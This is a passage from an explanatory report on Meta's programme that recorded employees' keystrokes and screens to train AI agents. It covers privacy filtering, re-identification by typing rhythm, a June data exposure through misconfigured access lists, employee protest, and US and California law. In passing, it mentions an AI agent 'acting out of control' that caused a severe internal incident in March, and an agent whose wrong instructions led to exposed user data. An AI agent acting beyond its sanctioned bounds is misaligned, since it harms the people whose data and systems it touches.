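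No published experiment appears to have compared an agent trained on recordings of everyday work with the same agent trained on an equal amount of assigned tasks. Meta could have run this comparison using MCI recordings and contractors' demonstrations in the same programs. It has published no results from MCI data, and Token Runner notes that accounts conflict on whether the company trained a model on that data at all.

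## The privacy safeguards and how they failed

Meta told employees that it would protect sensitive content in the MCI recordings, separate the data from their names, keep it out of performance reviews and tightly control who could open it. Any company would have struggled to keep some of these promises, because recordings of office work are full of private details that software can't reliably recognise. Controlling access was much simpler, but that was the promise that failed publicly. Eight weeks after the launch, Meta discovered that anyone at the company could open the data.

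### What Meta promised

Meta gave employees and reporters several assurances in the programme's first weeks:

- It would use the recordings only to train models, and not in performance reviews.
- Safeguards would protect "sensitive content".
- The programme had completed a privacy review.
- The data was "tightly controlled", with the same storage systems and access controls as Meta's other sensitive datasets.
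- The data would be "dissociated" from information identifying the employee.

Stone, the Meta spokesman, gave Reuters the assurances about use and sensitive content. Reuters' *Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course* quotes the word "dissociated" from Meta's question-and-answer document for staff. The other two assurances come from Bosworth's replies to worried employees on internal forums.

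When employees asked whether MCI had gone through a privacy review and what safeguards would prevent misuse, Bosworth said it had completed a review. "Not sure 'what kind' you mean but, the usual kind?" he added, according to screenshots obtained by Platformer. In that exchange, he did not say what the reviewers had examined or what conditions they had set.

His answer about Gmail was more revealing. He said worried employees might do best to keep personal email off their work computers, which made employees responsible for keeping private material out of the recordings. If Meta had had a filter that reliably removed private messages, he could have said so instead.

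Meta stood by its safeguards when it made its first concessions to employees. In his memo of 2 June, sixteen days before Meta found the flaw, Superintelligence Labs vice president Kasriel wrote that his team remained "confident in the privacy protections we put in place at launch", Neowin reported.

### What a filter can miss

Meta has not described how it filtered the recordings. The simplest method is to ignore certain apps, but this still captures private messages in approved apps. A filter can also search for patterns. Payment card numbers are fairly easy to find because they have a standard length and the last digit is calculated from the others by a fixed formula. But a raw keystroke log contains the digits one at a time, mixed with corrections, so the software has to rebuild the text before searching it.

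Passwords have no fixed pattern. A recorder can skip password fields, but people sometimes type one into the wrong window. If an employee accidentally types her password into a Slack message and deletes it before sending, the keystroke log still contains it.

Private information is hardest to filter when it can be recognised only by its meaning. "They've got my results and want to see me on Thursday" contains no name, number or medical term. A language model might recognise it as private, but it might also flag a colleague's message about the results of an advertising test. Better tools were becoming available. Platformer noted that OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a downloadable model that finds and removes personally identifiable information, in the week Meta announced MCI. The first message would be difficult even for such a tool, because nothing in it identifies anyone.

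A filter that works very well can still miss a lot when it has to check this much material. Suppose that 10,000 employees each had five private items on their screens every day, and that the filter caught 99% of them:

- 10,000 employees × 5 items = 50,000 private items a day
- 1% of 50,000 = 500 missed items a day
- 500 items × 40 working days, roughly the time MCI ran = 20,000 missed items

These figures are illustrative, but five items a day may be roughly right for people who handle their pay, health insurance and family life partly on a work laptop. One employee wrote in an internal comment, "I have accessed both personal tax and medical information through my work computer," and added that many thousands of colleagues had done the same (Ticong, 2026, *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*).

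Meta could have made the filter stricter, but that would have made the training data less useful. An agent learning to move a meeting and notify the attendees needs recordings that show who they are, and blacking out every name would remove that information. Replacing each name with a consistent substitute, as the data seller OOAK does, keeps the task understandable. It also keeps the pattern of who writes to whom, and a colleague could probably recognise a small team from that pattern alone.

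Screens also show information about people who never agreed to be recorded. From June, an employee could pause the recording for 30 minutes, for example before booking a doctor's appointment, but she couldn't predict when a colleague would message her about his divorce. If she opened the chat while the recording was running, it would capture his message, and removing her name from the recording wouldn't protect his privacy.

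### Removing names and recognising typists

Meta did not explain what it meant by "dissociated". It probably removed the employee's name or staff number from each record, perhaps replacing it with a random code. This is a common first step in de-identification, and it prevents anyone from looking up a person's activity by name or staff number.

Recordings stored without employees' names aren't anonymous, because the content often identifies the person. Gmail and Slack usually show the user's picture or initials in a corner of the window. Emails begin with "Hi Maria" and end with a signature. If the records from one laptop share a code, a single screenshot with Maria's name on it identifies all of them. Without a shared code, each screenshot has to be identified separately, but Meta would also find it harder to put the steps of a task in order, which it needed to do for training.

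A person's typing rhythm can identify her even after every name has been removed. Researchers measure how long she holds each key and how long she takes to reach the next one. In the taxi claim log in the section on training, the employee held T for 62 milliseconds, pressed A 79 milliseconds after releasing T, and held A for 69 milliseconds. Four letters are far too few to identify anyone, but over a few sentences the timings form a pattern that differs from person to person.

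In *TypeNet* (2021), Acien, Morales and colleagues used typing samples from 168,000 people on ordinary keyboards to test a neural network that decides whether the same person typed two samples. The network can wrongly accept a stranger or reject the right person, and a stricter threshold makes the first error rarer but the second more common. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, both were 2.2%. In *KVC-onGoing* (2024), a later competition with data from more than 185,000 people, Stragapede and colleagues report an equal error rate of 3.33% for the best system on desktop keyboards.

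An error rate of 2.2% is low for checking whether a typist is who she claims to be, but less impressive for finding one unknown typist among many. If someone compared an unlabelled MCI sample with known samples from 10,000 employees, about 220 of the wrong people would match. A second sample would cut that number to about 5 if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because two people who type alike on Monday tend to type alike on Tuesday. Still, a whole day's work contains hundreds of samples, and the searcher could also use the apps and working hours to narrow the candidates.

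Participants in these studies copied set sentences, so the error rates for everyday office typing may differ. The method also requires samples from known typists, which an employer can collect far more easily than an outsider. No report suggests that Meta or any of its employees tried to identify people this way.

Typing rhythm is one of the easier risks to remove. OpenCUA combines individual key presses into a single action such as "type taxi", which discards the timings, and its agents still learn well from the data. Meta's plan in June to summarise activity instead of keeping the exact words might also have discarded the timings, if Meta had deleted the original logs too.

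### Deleting one person's recordings

Meta told employees in the question-and-answer document that it could not look up or delete an individual's records because the data was dissociated. European law gives people a right to have their data deleted in many circumstances, so this was a problem for any messages from Europe that MCI had captured.

If a former employee asked Meta to delete her recordings, Meta could find them if it had kept a list of which code belonged to which person, but so could anyone else with access to the list. If Meta had destroyed the list, it would have to search the content of the recordings. A search for her name would return colleagues' messages that mention her and miss the thousands of clicks and screenshots in which it doesn't appear. Meta could try to recognise her by her typing, but it would have to build the kind of identification system that dissociation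 was supposed to rule out.

Preparing recordings for training makes them harder to delete, because engineers cut them into tasks, add descriptions and save the results in new tables. Deleting the original leaves these copies in place unless someone has tracked where each piece went. If Meta had also trained a model on the data, it could not delete one employee's data from the model separately, because training adjusts the same parameters for everyone's examples. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without that employee's recordings, which is very expensive for a large model. Researchers are working on cheaper approximations, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to prove that the data no longer affects the model.

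Meta laid off about 8,000 employees worldwide on 20 May, a month into the recording. The tables may have contained up to four weeks of work by those in the United States. Meta has not said how long it keeps the recordings or whether it deleted those of former employees.

### The exposure in June

Meta discovered on Thursday 18 June that more people could open MCI data than it had intended. Kasriel later told staff that the company had addressed the problem within four hours. But the first fix failed, and Meta had to restrict access further, according to WIRED.

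Most employees appear to have learned of the problem on Monday 22 June, when an engineer issued an internal security notice about "employee data across 45,000 hive tables", which anyone inside Meta had been able to open. A hive table is a database table that might hold a few rows or billions, so 45,000 of them could contain anything from a sample of the MCI data to nearly all of it. Kasriel referred only to "some MCI-derived data".

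Ticong points out that nobody has confirmed whether the exposed records included the tax and medical details employees had worried about. But the tables did hold private conversations, along with AI prompts, transcriptions and performance data. Either Meta did not count private conversations as "sensitive content" or its safeguards had not removed them before the data reached these tables.

Meta classified the incident as a SEV 2, according to the Business Insider report *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026). SEVs are Meta's internal reports of serious incidents, graded from 0, the most severe, to 5, so this was the third-highest grade. Among Meta's other recent security problems, an AI agent acting out of control caused a severe incident inside the company in March, and a flaw in its AI chatbot let people take over Instagram accounts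 in May.

Employees posted many comments on internal forums on Monday. Some asked how the privacy review had failed to prevent this. Others asked whether everyone whose data might have been exposed could attend the meeting about what had gone wrong, WIRED reported. If Meta had dissociated the data from individual employees as promised, that request would have been hard to grant, because the company would have had no simple way to list the people in the tables. It would also have struggled to tell an employee which of her conversations had been open to colleagues.

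By then, sources told WIRED, Meta had marked the incident as closed, which probably meant that its engineers considered the immediate fault fixed. Clayton, the company's spokesman, at first confirmed only that Meta was investigating. As WIRED was publishing its article, he added that the company was pausing the programme indefinitely. Several hours passed before Meta told its employees, some of whom were confused to find the software still running on their laptops. Kasriel announced the pause internally late on Monday and gave the account of the fix on 18 June.

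It isn't clear how long the data had been open. Meta found the flaw on 18 June, but it could have existed for an hour or for most of the eight weeks since the launch. Meta also hasn't said when the first fix stopped working or when the final one took effect.

### How restricted data became open to everyone

Bosworth explained in an internal post on 22 June that "we had misconfigured ACLs". An ACL, or access control list, specifies who may open a file or table. He also acknowledged that the programme's implementation had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review, and promised to share the findings.

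In late June Bosworth told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, that a researcher "working downstream with that data" had "put it in a place it wasn't supposed to go". The data had been "transformed" by then. He described the original recordings as "quite secure", with only a handful of people able to access them, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*.

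The explanations are compatible. In many data systems, a new table gets the access settings of the place where it is saved, not those of the table it came from. Suppose a researcher reads a restricted table of raw recordings, groups the clicks into tasks and saves the result in a shared workspace. The original table is still restricted, but every employee who can open the workspace can read the new one. The workspace's access list is wrong for this data, even though it may have been right for everything else stored there.

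This could also explain why the first fix failed. If an automated job produced the tables, its next run might have created new ones with the same open settings after engineers had corrected the old ones. There may also have been other copies that nobody knew about on the first day. Meta has not said what went wrong.

A privacy review before launch can't easily catch a mistake of this kind. Reviewers assess a plan for who will have access and where the data will go, but a researcher can depart from that plan two months later. Preventing that requires controls that keep working after launch. For example, a program could search every few hours for tables containing MCI data and lock any that unauthorized people could open. Bosworth implied in his post that the review had set adequate standards and that Meta had not met them. In April he had cited the completed review to reassure employees, but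 it could show only that the plan was acceptable.

WIRED notes that Meta has begun handing some of its privacy and security reviews to AI. It was unclear whether AI had any part in the access problem, and Bosworth's explanation, that a researcher saved data in the wrong place, doesn't depend on AI being involved. More than 1,600 employees had warned in a petition in May that collecting this data created a risk of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure". They could predict that without knowing how Meta configured its tables, because the programme had created a large store of sensitive data for researchers to use.

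### Access and misuse

The exposure made it possible for people to open the data, but it does not show that anyone did. Meta has about 70,000 employees, judging by the size of the May layoffs, and most would have had no reason to look for these tables. Clayton said on 22 June that Meta had "no indication at this time" of improper access by employees. Bosworth later said he did not suspect foul play and that there had been "no breach", evidently meaning that no outsider had got in.

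Rollet and Dixit write that one employee was "incensed" about the exposure but reported seeing no evidence of malicious access. The employee objected that Meta hadn't locked the data down as it had promised.

Clayton made his statement before the investigation was complete, so it shows only that Meta had found nothing by then. The investigators could find out more, because large databases usually keep a record of who ran which query. Bosworth wrote that Meta needed to "track down every data access and understand it". But these records don't show why someone ran a query, so a data scientist who opened a table because its name came up in a search would look much like a colleague curious about other people's conversations. Meta also hasn't said what would count as "improper" when its own settings gave everyone access.

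The exposure weakened the promise about performance reviews, even if nobody misused the data. Meta could enforce its limits on how people used the data only if it controlled who could read it, and for an unknown period it didn't. While the tables were open, a manager could have read an employee's private conversations and judged her differently without mentioning them in a review. There is no evidence that this happened.

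### Whether Meta trained a model on the recordings

According to Paul and Rozen, Bosworth said at the town hall on 2 July that the ongoing review of the incident indicated no employee data had been included in AI training. Yet Zuckerberg had told employees on 30 April that Meta was using the programme to feed a very large amount of content into the AI model.

Zuckerberg was most likely describing the plan. He spoke nine days after the announcement, when Meta had little data and would still have had to filter it and divide it into tasks. Executives often describe what a project is meant to do as though it were already doing it. If Zuckerberg did that, he gave employees a misleading picture of how far the work had got, but Bosworth's statement could be entirely true.

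Bosworth may also have been talking about only part of the data. Investigators who trace every use of the exposed tables can see whether a training run read them, but they would have to check MCI recordings stored elsewhere separately. Paul and Rozen's wording doesn't make clear whether he meant all of the data or only the exposed tables.

He could have used "employee data" narrowly, to exclude recordings from which Meta had removed the names, but that seems less likely because the engineer's security notice used the same words for the contents of the exposed tables.

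It is hard to tell what Bosworth counted as training. By late June, one of Meta's researchers had been working with a transformed version of the recordings. Bosworth also told Thompson that MCI had been collecting too much repetitive data. "Variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing," he said, explaining that repeated examples in effect collapse into one. According to SQ Magazine, Kasriel told staff that Meta had already gathered enough to evaluate the long-term value.

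Meta could have found the repetition without training a model, by counting how many recordings showed someone answering a Slack message. To measure whether the recordings improve an agent, researchers would normally train one small model with the data and another without it, then compare the two. If Meta had run such tests by 2 July, Bosworth's statement would be true only of the models it releases, or only of the data in the incident. Otherwise, Meta still didn't know how useful the recordings were more than two months after it began collecting them.

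Bosworth promised on 22 June to share what the investigation found, but Meta does not appear to have published any findings. Pausing the software did not delete the existing recordings, and Bosworth did not tell Thompson what would happen to them. If Meta did not train a model on them, it could remove everything MCI collected by erasing the tables and their copies.

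## How employee protest changed the programme

In April, Meta did not let employees refuse MCI, but by July it had promised that any restart would be opt-in. Employees protested for much of that time, and in June they won pauses and exemptions. Meta stopped recording only after the data had been exposed, and it is harder to tell how much the protest contributed to that decision or to the opt-in promise.

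### The refusal in April

An engineering manager asked on Meta's internal communication platform how workers could opt out. Bosworth answered, "There is no option to opt out on your corporate laptop," according to Common Dreams. Another employee told him, "Your callousness to the concerns of your own employees is concerning."

The rule may not have applied to everyone. Employees who later petitioned against MCI wrote of a "selective opt-out afforded to executives", which they took as a sign that Meta's leaders had little confidence in the safeguards. Meta does not appear to have answered this publicly, but heise describes the exemptions Meta offered in June as an expansion of existing ones, so some people were probably exempt before then. Meta may have exempted executives for the ordinary reason that their screens can show legal advice or acquisition plans. That reason would also apply to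 a junior lawyer or a recruiter, but Meta did not offer exemptions to employees who handle sensitive content until June.

Refusing was also easier in practice than Bosworth's answer suggested. Some employees who were reluctant to sign the petition protested quietly by delaying the installation and putting up with repeated notifications, according to WIRED's *An Engineer’s Post Protesting Laptop Surveillance Is Going Viral Inside Meta* (2026). They did not know how long Meta would tolerate this, but there are no reports that it punished anyone for it.

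### What employees objected to

Employees' most concrete worry was that the software would collect sensitive information such as passwords, credit card details and immigration documents. *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* called it "inevitable" that MCI would collect Social Security numbers and protected health information. Bosworth's advice to keep personal email off work computers would not have prevented this. An employee whose visa Meta sponsors has to send her immigration papers to Meta, and she may well choose her health insurance on her work laptop.

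The signers also doubted that Meta would keep the data safe. They pointed out that the Irish data protection authority had fined the company €91 million in 2024 for storing users' passwords in plain text. In March 2026, an employee had followed wrong instructions from an AI agent and exposed sensitive user data. The signers said that employees had asked about privacy reviews but had not received a completed one. Bosworth had said that MCI passed a review, so Meta may have completed one without showing it to them.

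Better filters and stricter access controls could have addressed those worries, but not the objection that employees had not consented. The signers wrote that companies should not be allowed to exploit employees by "nonconsensually extracting their data" to train AI. They argued that "intrusive, coercive, non-consensual data collection" contradicted Zuckerberg's statement that Meta believed in "empowering individuals".

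An engineer made a similar argument in an internal post that nearly 20,000 colleagues saw within days. The engineer enjoyed using AI to write software but said that having one's screen recorded "feels like an invasion of my privacy". The engineer also did not want to live in a world where people, "employees or otherwise", are "exploited for their training data". The post described MCI as only "a small turn of the temperature knob", but typical of the systems that people would be compelled to build.

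Futurism called it "a little rich" that Meta's employees were shocked, given how the company had treated its users' privacy. Many of the employees had built products that track what people click. That may make their objection inconsistent, but it doesn't make the recording more acceptable. Futurism's criticism also doesn't apply to the engineer's argument, which covered people outside Meta as well.

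### Posts, fliers and a petition

The petition began circulating around 7 May, just over two weeks after the announcement. On 12 May employees left fliers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet paper dispensers. They read "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" and gave the petition's address, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta employees protest against mouse tracking tech at US offices* (2026). *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports fliers in at least five offices. Two employees told WIRED that Meta had removed some of the posters, and that those on bathroom walls seemed to stay up longer. Meta declined to comment on this.

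Fliers were also on the walls on 20 May, the day of the layoffs, but probably few people saw them that day because Meta's head of human resources had told employees to work from home. *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, also quotes a post by Mack Ward, a software engineer at Meta. He urged colleagues to sign the petition and wrote that it was "not too late to pump the brakes" on AI. More than 2,000 people liked his post.

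The petition had more than 1,000 signatures by then. It had passed 1,500 by 3 June and 1,600 by the middle of the month, and Business Standard put the count at more than 1,800 in September. Meta had about 78,000 employees before the layoffs and about 70,000 afterwards, so the signers made up a little over 1% of the workforce in May and about 2.6% in September. The share was probably higher among employees in the United States, the only ones MCI recorded.

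The protest almost certainly had more supporters than the petition had signers. Ward's post had about twice as many likes as the petition had signatures at the time, and liking a post is a less public commitment than signing a letter to the chief executive. The signers included many engineers, as well as a product designer, a marketing manager and one of Meta's lawyers. Most gave their full name and job title, but some gave only a first name. Most employees did not sign, and nobody knows how many of them supported MCI, didn't care or were afraid to object.

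The protest also spread to Britain, where Meta did not install the software. Employees there were already trying to form a union with United Tech and Allied Workers, and WIRED reported that MCI was the main reason. They were concerned about their American colleagues and worried that Meta might extend the programme. Eleanor Payne, a union representative, called it "a breakdown of trust". One London employee changed their name on Meta's internal platforms to "Union Rep" and told Bansal that hundreds of people had signed up.

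### The concessions of 2 June

Kasriel, the Superintelligence Labs vice president, announced the first changes in a memo on 2 June. Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption. *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) quotes him as acknowledging concerns about "personal data on work devices, battery life, and wanting more control". He still defended the original privacy protections, saying they had gone through "several layers of risk review".

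The pause was meant to let employees "catch up on something personal", such as booking an appointment, and recording then resumed automatically. The reports mention no limit on how often employees could use it. If there was none, an employee could have avoided recording for a whole eight-hour day by pausing it every half hour, but she would have been recorded whenever she forgot.

According to Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*, full exemptions were only for remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who regularly handled sensitive information and people who could not easily keep a laptop plugged in. Not wanting to train an AI model was not a listed reason for exemption. The memo's other changes were lower battery use, summaries in place of exact words and tighter access to the raw data.

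TNW's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* called the pause a concession but not a retreat, and suggested that Meta saw the backlash as a communication problem. That suggestion is a little unfair, because summarising what people typed would have reduced what Meta collected. But most of the changes dealt with the inconvenience and risk of the recording, and Meta still did not accept that employees had a right to refuse it.

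Employees opposed to MCI replied that the changes did not go far enough. They wrote that they would continue to demand that Zuckerberg and his team "scrap MCI entirely, immediately, forever". The petition had likewise called on Meta not to collect such data from employees at all, including contingent workers and interns. Even a fully voluntary programme would not have met that demand, although it would have answered much of the signers' argument about consent.

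### What caused each change

There is good evidence that protest led to the June concessions. Kasriel's memo responded explicitly to complaints that employees had been making for weeks. Four days before the memo, Reuters had reported that MCI collected more than Meta first described, including messages from Europe, and this may have added to the pressure. But Meta probably needed more than a weekend and two working days to build a pause function and plan new exemptions, so it had most likely started before the article appeared.

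Meta was softening other plans at the time. Zuckerberg called off the November layoffs on 19 May, when employees were "in open revolt", according to the Reuters account in The Pragmatic Engineer. The account does not establish that the revolt changed his mind, but it makes it less likely that Meta's leaders were unaware of or indifferent to the anger when they approved the concessions two weeks later.

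Meta paused MCI on 22 June, after the data was exposed. Without the exposure, it would probably have kept recording under the June terms, which were less than three weeks old. But the exposure alone doesn't explain the timing, because Meta went on recording for four days after it discovered the flaw, and stopped only once many critical comments had appeared on internal forums and WIRED had begun asking questions. Meta may have needed those days to discover that its first fix had failed. But the employees' reaction probably also made it harder to fix the settings and keep recording, especially since they had predicted an unauthorised disclosure in their petition.

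A former employee who helped organise the resistance told WIRED that when workers raised concerns, "leadership doubled down". This describes April and May better than June, when Meta made changes. But limiting access to the raw data, as Meta promised that month, would not have stopped a researcher from saving a processed version in the wrong place.

On 2 July, after both the protest and the exposure, Bosworth promised to make the recording opt-in. This addressed the objection about consent that employees had been raising since April. The exposure alone gave Meta a reason to restrict access and delete data, but not to ask for volunteers. It still mattered because it had already stopped the programme, so keeping the recording compulsory would have meant restarting it for people whose private conversations Meta had just failed to protect.

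By late June, Bosworth considered MCI's data too repetitive, so Meta had less to lose by letting objectors opt out of the programme by not signing up. The terms he promised would also apply only to a restart that might never happen. Paul and Rozen described Meta's executives as moderating parts of the wider reorganisation that summer "without fundamentally changing course".

### Meta's case for compulsory recording

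Meta had a reasonable case for recording employees without asking each one. It owned the laptops and was paying employees for the hours it recorded. It had told them about the software and promised not to use the data in performance reviews. Zuckerberg assured them that "no human is looking at or watching" what they did on their computers. Employers also require many things employees would rather not do. For example, an engineer generally can't opt out of having colleagues review her code.

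This case is strongest for the programme as Meta first described it. The keys someone presses to save a spreadsheet reveal little about her, and the spreadsheet belongs to the company. The case is much weaker for a screenshot of a message about a colleague's illness, because owning the laptop doesn't give the company a good reason to use the message for training.

The argument about paid time also has a gap. A salary pays for the work, but MCI used the same hours to produce training data as well, which AI companies otherwise buy. An employee who joined Meta in 2020 could not have considered this when she agreed to her salary. Being notified did not give her a choice, and the notice was incomplete if her colleagues read the log files correctly. She also could not check whether anyone used the recordings to judge her work.

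Meta could also have asked for volunteers. WIRED notes that other companies developing agents had typically collected such recordings from volunteers, some of them paid. This might have cost Meta more and given it a less representative sample, but the research would still have been possible.

### Consent when a job may be at stake

A person consents to something only if she knows what she is agreeing to and can refuse without suffering for it. Employees who clicked the pop-up that enabled MCI did not consent in this sense, because Bosworth had not allowed them to refuse.

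Even if employees had been free to refuse, the layoffs would have made refusing seem risky without any threat from Meta. After the company confirmed the layoffs in April, employees waited four weeks to learn who would lose their jobs. For example, an employee who earns $200,000 a year and would need six months to find another job would lose $100,000 in pay if she were laid off. If she thought that refusing would raise her chance of losing her job from 10% to 12%, refusing would cost her an average of $2,000. Someone on an employer-sponsored visa could also have to leave the country after losing their job.

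Employees had reason to connect cooperation on AI with job security, though there is no evidence that Meta considered anyone's attitude to MCI when it chose whom to lay off. That month, Meta was moving people into a new AI engineering team, which was to build tools with MCI's data. It told managers that participation was not optional and promised that people who joined would be safe from the layoffs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some employees called the transfers a "draft". One asked in an internal chat seen by Bansal, "Getting drafted, can I switch with someone getting laid off instead?"

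Meta employees who disliked these terms could resign, and many are well paid and have skills that other companies want. The London organiser said colleagues had long considered high pay a "fair deal" for the risk of losing their jobs, until Meta added invasive monitoring and other demands. But resigning had become riskier, because technology companies had laid off more than 150,000 people in 2026 by mid-June, according to Bansal, and an employee who left over MCI would have been competing with many others for a new job.

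Making the recording opt-in would remove much of this pressure, because an employee who did nothing would not be recorded. At the July town hall, Bosworth described participation as contributing to a "great human survey". "For people who are comfortable, that's great," he said, and for everyone else "it is not an issue".

Whether that would be true depends on details Meta has not given. If managers could see who had volunteered, some employees would sign up to look enthusiastic, especially as Futurism reports that Meta already considers employees' use of AI in performance reviews. Volunteers would also need to be able to change their minds. Under MCI's original rules, Meta said it could not find or delete one person's recordings, so withdrawing would have stopped only future recording. Opt-in would also not protect colleagues who had declined if their messages appeared on a volunteer's screen.

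Employees could instead negotiate the terms together so that nobody would have to stand out by refusing, which is one attraction of the British union drive. Emily Mazo, a Columbia University researcher who studies collective action by technology workers, told Bansal that companies could be required to give elected worker representatives seats on their boards. Such representatives could bargain over which apps Meta records, how long it keeps the recordings and pay for them. But they could not reasonably agree to the recording of an employee's medical messages on her behalf, so she would still need a way to refuse.

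## What the law allows in the United States and Europe

An American employer may generally record what employees do on company computers if it tells them. An employer in the European Union also needs a legal ground for the recording, may collect only what its purpose requires, and often has to stop if an employee objects. Meta never explained publicly why it didn't record its European employees' laptops, but this legal difference is the most likely reason.

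Carolan (2026) writes in *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* that EU privacy law does not permit this kind of surveillance. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a programme that records employees to train AI, so this is a prediction. It is probably right, judging by how European authorities have treated employers who recorded keystrokes and screens for other reasons.

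### The federal wiretap law

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA) makes it a crime to intercept the contents of an email or chat message. It also lets people whose messages were intercepted sue, and a court can award each of them $10,000 or more. Employers usually rely on its exceptions for consent and for the ordinary course of business.

Under the consent exception, a message can be intercepted if one party to it agrees, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. American courts generally accept consent that an employer requires for using its equipment, and they often infer consent when someone keeps using a system after learning it is monitored. An employee who clicked MCI's pop-up therefore probably consented under the ECPA, even though Bosworth had told staff they could not refuse.

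An employee's consent covers only what she agreed to. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a saleswoman had accepted that her employer would monitor her sales calls. A supervisor then listened to a call in which she told a friend about her job interview at another company. The appeals court held that the employer could listen to a personal call only long enough to determine that it was personal. Meta's MCI software had no way to turn itself off when an employee opened a private message in Gmail. If it also copied employees' clipboards without telling them, as the analysis of the log files suggested, Meta could hardly argue that they had agreed to that.

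The business exception is a weaker defence for Meta than consent. It grew out of cases in which supervisors listened in on customer calls as a normal part of running the business. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit over Google's scanning of Gmail messages for advertising, because the scanning was not needed to deliver email. Another judge in the same district read the exception more broadly. Training an AI model has even less to do with delivering messages than advertising does.

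Much of the recording may not have counted as interception. Federal appeals courts have usually held that interception means capturing a message while it is travelling, so a screenshot of an email that arrived yesterday would not count. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal court in California dismissed a charge against a man who had put a recording device on the cable between a keyboard and a computer, because the keystrokes had not yet been sent anywhere. Other courts have doubted this reasoning, but the case shows how poorly a 1986 law fits a program that records the screen and keyboard instead of network traffic.

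California's wiretap law is stricter, because it requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. It could in theory help a relative who wrote to an employee's personal Gmail account and had never heard of MCI. But courts have often held that people who send emails or chat messages can't expect them to be confidential in this sense, because the senders know the recipient will have a written copy.

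In ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy group, tells workers that on a machine issued by an employer, "you should expect that there's some type of monitoring". Her advice is consistent with current law.

### Notice laws in three states

Connecticut, Delaware and New York have laws specifically about telling employees that their employer monitors them electronically.

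| State | Notice the employer must give | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut (1998) | Written notice in advance of the types of monitoring, also posted at work | $500 for a first violation, rising to $3,000 |
| Delaware (2001) | A notice on each day the employee uses company email or internet, or one notice that she acknowledges | $100 per violation |
| New York (2022) | Written notice on hiring, which the employee acknowledges, also posted at work | $500 for a first violation, rising to $3,000 |

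Meta probably met most of these requirements before it announced MCI. Large employers routinely have new staff sign a policy that lets the company monitor all use of its systems. In New York, a policy signed in 2023 could cover a programme that started in 2026, because the employer does not have to explain why it wants the data. None of the three laws lets an employee refuse.

Connecticut's law is the most demanding, because the notice has to describe the types of monitoring. An employee there might argue that a notice about keystrokes and occasional screenshots did not cover her clipboard. But the law applies to information collected on the employer's premises, so Meta could reply that it does not protect someone working from home. Even if she won, Meta would only have to pay the state a fine of a few thousand dollars.

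### California's privacy law

California, where Meta has its headquarters, is the only state with a general privacy law that fully covers employees. The California Consumer Privacy Act was written for shoppers and app users, and most of its rules did not apply to employment data until January 2023. Since then, Meta's employees in California have had much the same privacy rights against the company as Instagram users have.

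An employer must tell an employee, at or before collection, what categories of personal information it collects, why, and how long it will keep them. Meta gave the purpose of MCI in the memo and the pop-up, but whether it also gave a retention period is not publicly known. The categories can be broad, and one of the law's examples is "internet or other electronic network activity". A notice in those words might well cover the web addresses that employees found in the logs, but it would be harder to argue that it covers a paragraph copied from a medical letter.

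California's rule on purposes resembles European law. A business may use personal information only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purpose of collecting it, or for another compatible purpose the business has disclosed. Under the state's regulations, the purpose must also fit what the person would reasonably expect, unless the person consents. Meta could answer that training was the purpose of MCI from the beginning and that it said so. This is a good answer for clicks and menus, but much less convincing for the full text of private conversations, which Meta did not need to teach a model to use a menu. California's privacy agency could have made that objection under existing law.

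Regulations in force since January 2026 also require a business to write a risk assessment before most new uses of sensitive personal information, which includes immigration status, health information, account passwords and the contents of emails not addressed to the business. The "usual kind" of privacy review that Bosworth mentioned may have included such an assessment.

Meta's position on deletion was weaker than it appeared. Californians can ask a business to delete the data it has collected from them, though Paul and Sterling describe the deletion of one person's data as a European requirement. Exceptions include internal uses that the person would reasonably expect. A business also doesn't have to re-identify data that it no longer keeps in identifiable form. Meta appears to have been invoking this last exception when it said that MCI data was "dissociated". But California law treats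 data as de-identified only if it can't reasonably be linked to a person and the business publicly promises not to try to re-identify it. A screenshot of an inbox with the owner's name at the top doesn't meet the first condition.

The law gives employees no general right to refuse collection. They can opt out of the sale of their data, but Meta was not selling it. They can also limit some uses of sensitive information, but only if the business uses it to infer things about them, and Meta would deny doing that.

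Individuals can sue under the act only after certain data breaches, for roughly $100 to $800 each. For 10,000 Californian employees, that would total $1 million to $8 million. The employees would have to show that someone without authorisation had taken or disclosed certain kinds of unencrypted data, such as a name together with a Social Security number. The exposure in June may have involved such data, but Meta says it has no indication that anyone improperly accessed it. The attorney general and the privacy agency can enforce the rest of the act, but neither is known to have acted over MCI.

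### Protection for the protest

American law protected employees' right to protest against the recording more than it protected them from being recorded. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied the act to seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop in Baltimore, and upheld an order to give them their jobs back.

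The petition against MCI is a clearer case under the National Labor Relations Act, because monitoring is a working condition and hundreds of people asking the chief executive to end it are plainly acting together. Meta could not lawfully have fired them for signing, but it had no duty to agree with them or even to negotiate. If its American employees had been in a union, Meta would probably have had to bargain before installing the software, because the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, ruled in 1997 that an employer must bargain over hidden cameras.

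The protection has gaps, and some of them matter here:

- Supervisors are outside the act, so the engineering manager who asked how to opt out may have had less protection than the people reporting to him or her.
- Employers can usually ban leaflets in working areas. Meta could more easily justify taking down a flier in a meeting room than one in a bathroom, unless it left other notices in the same place.
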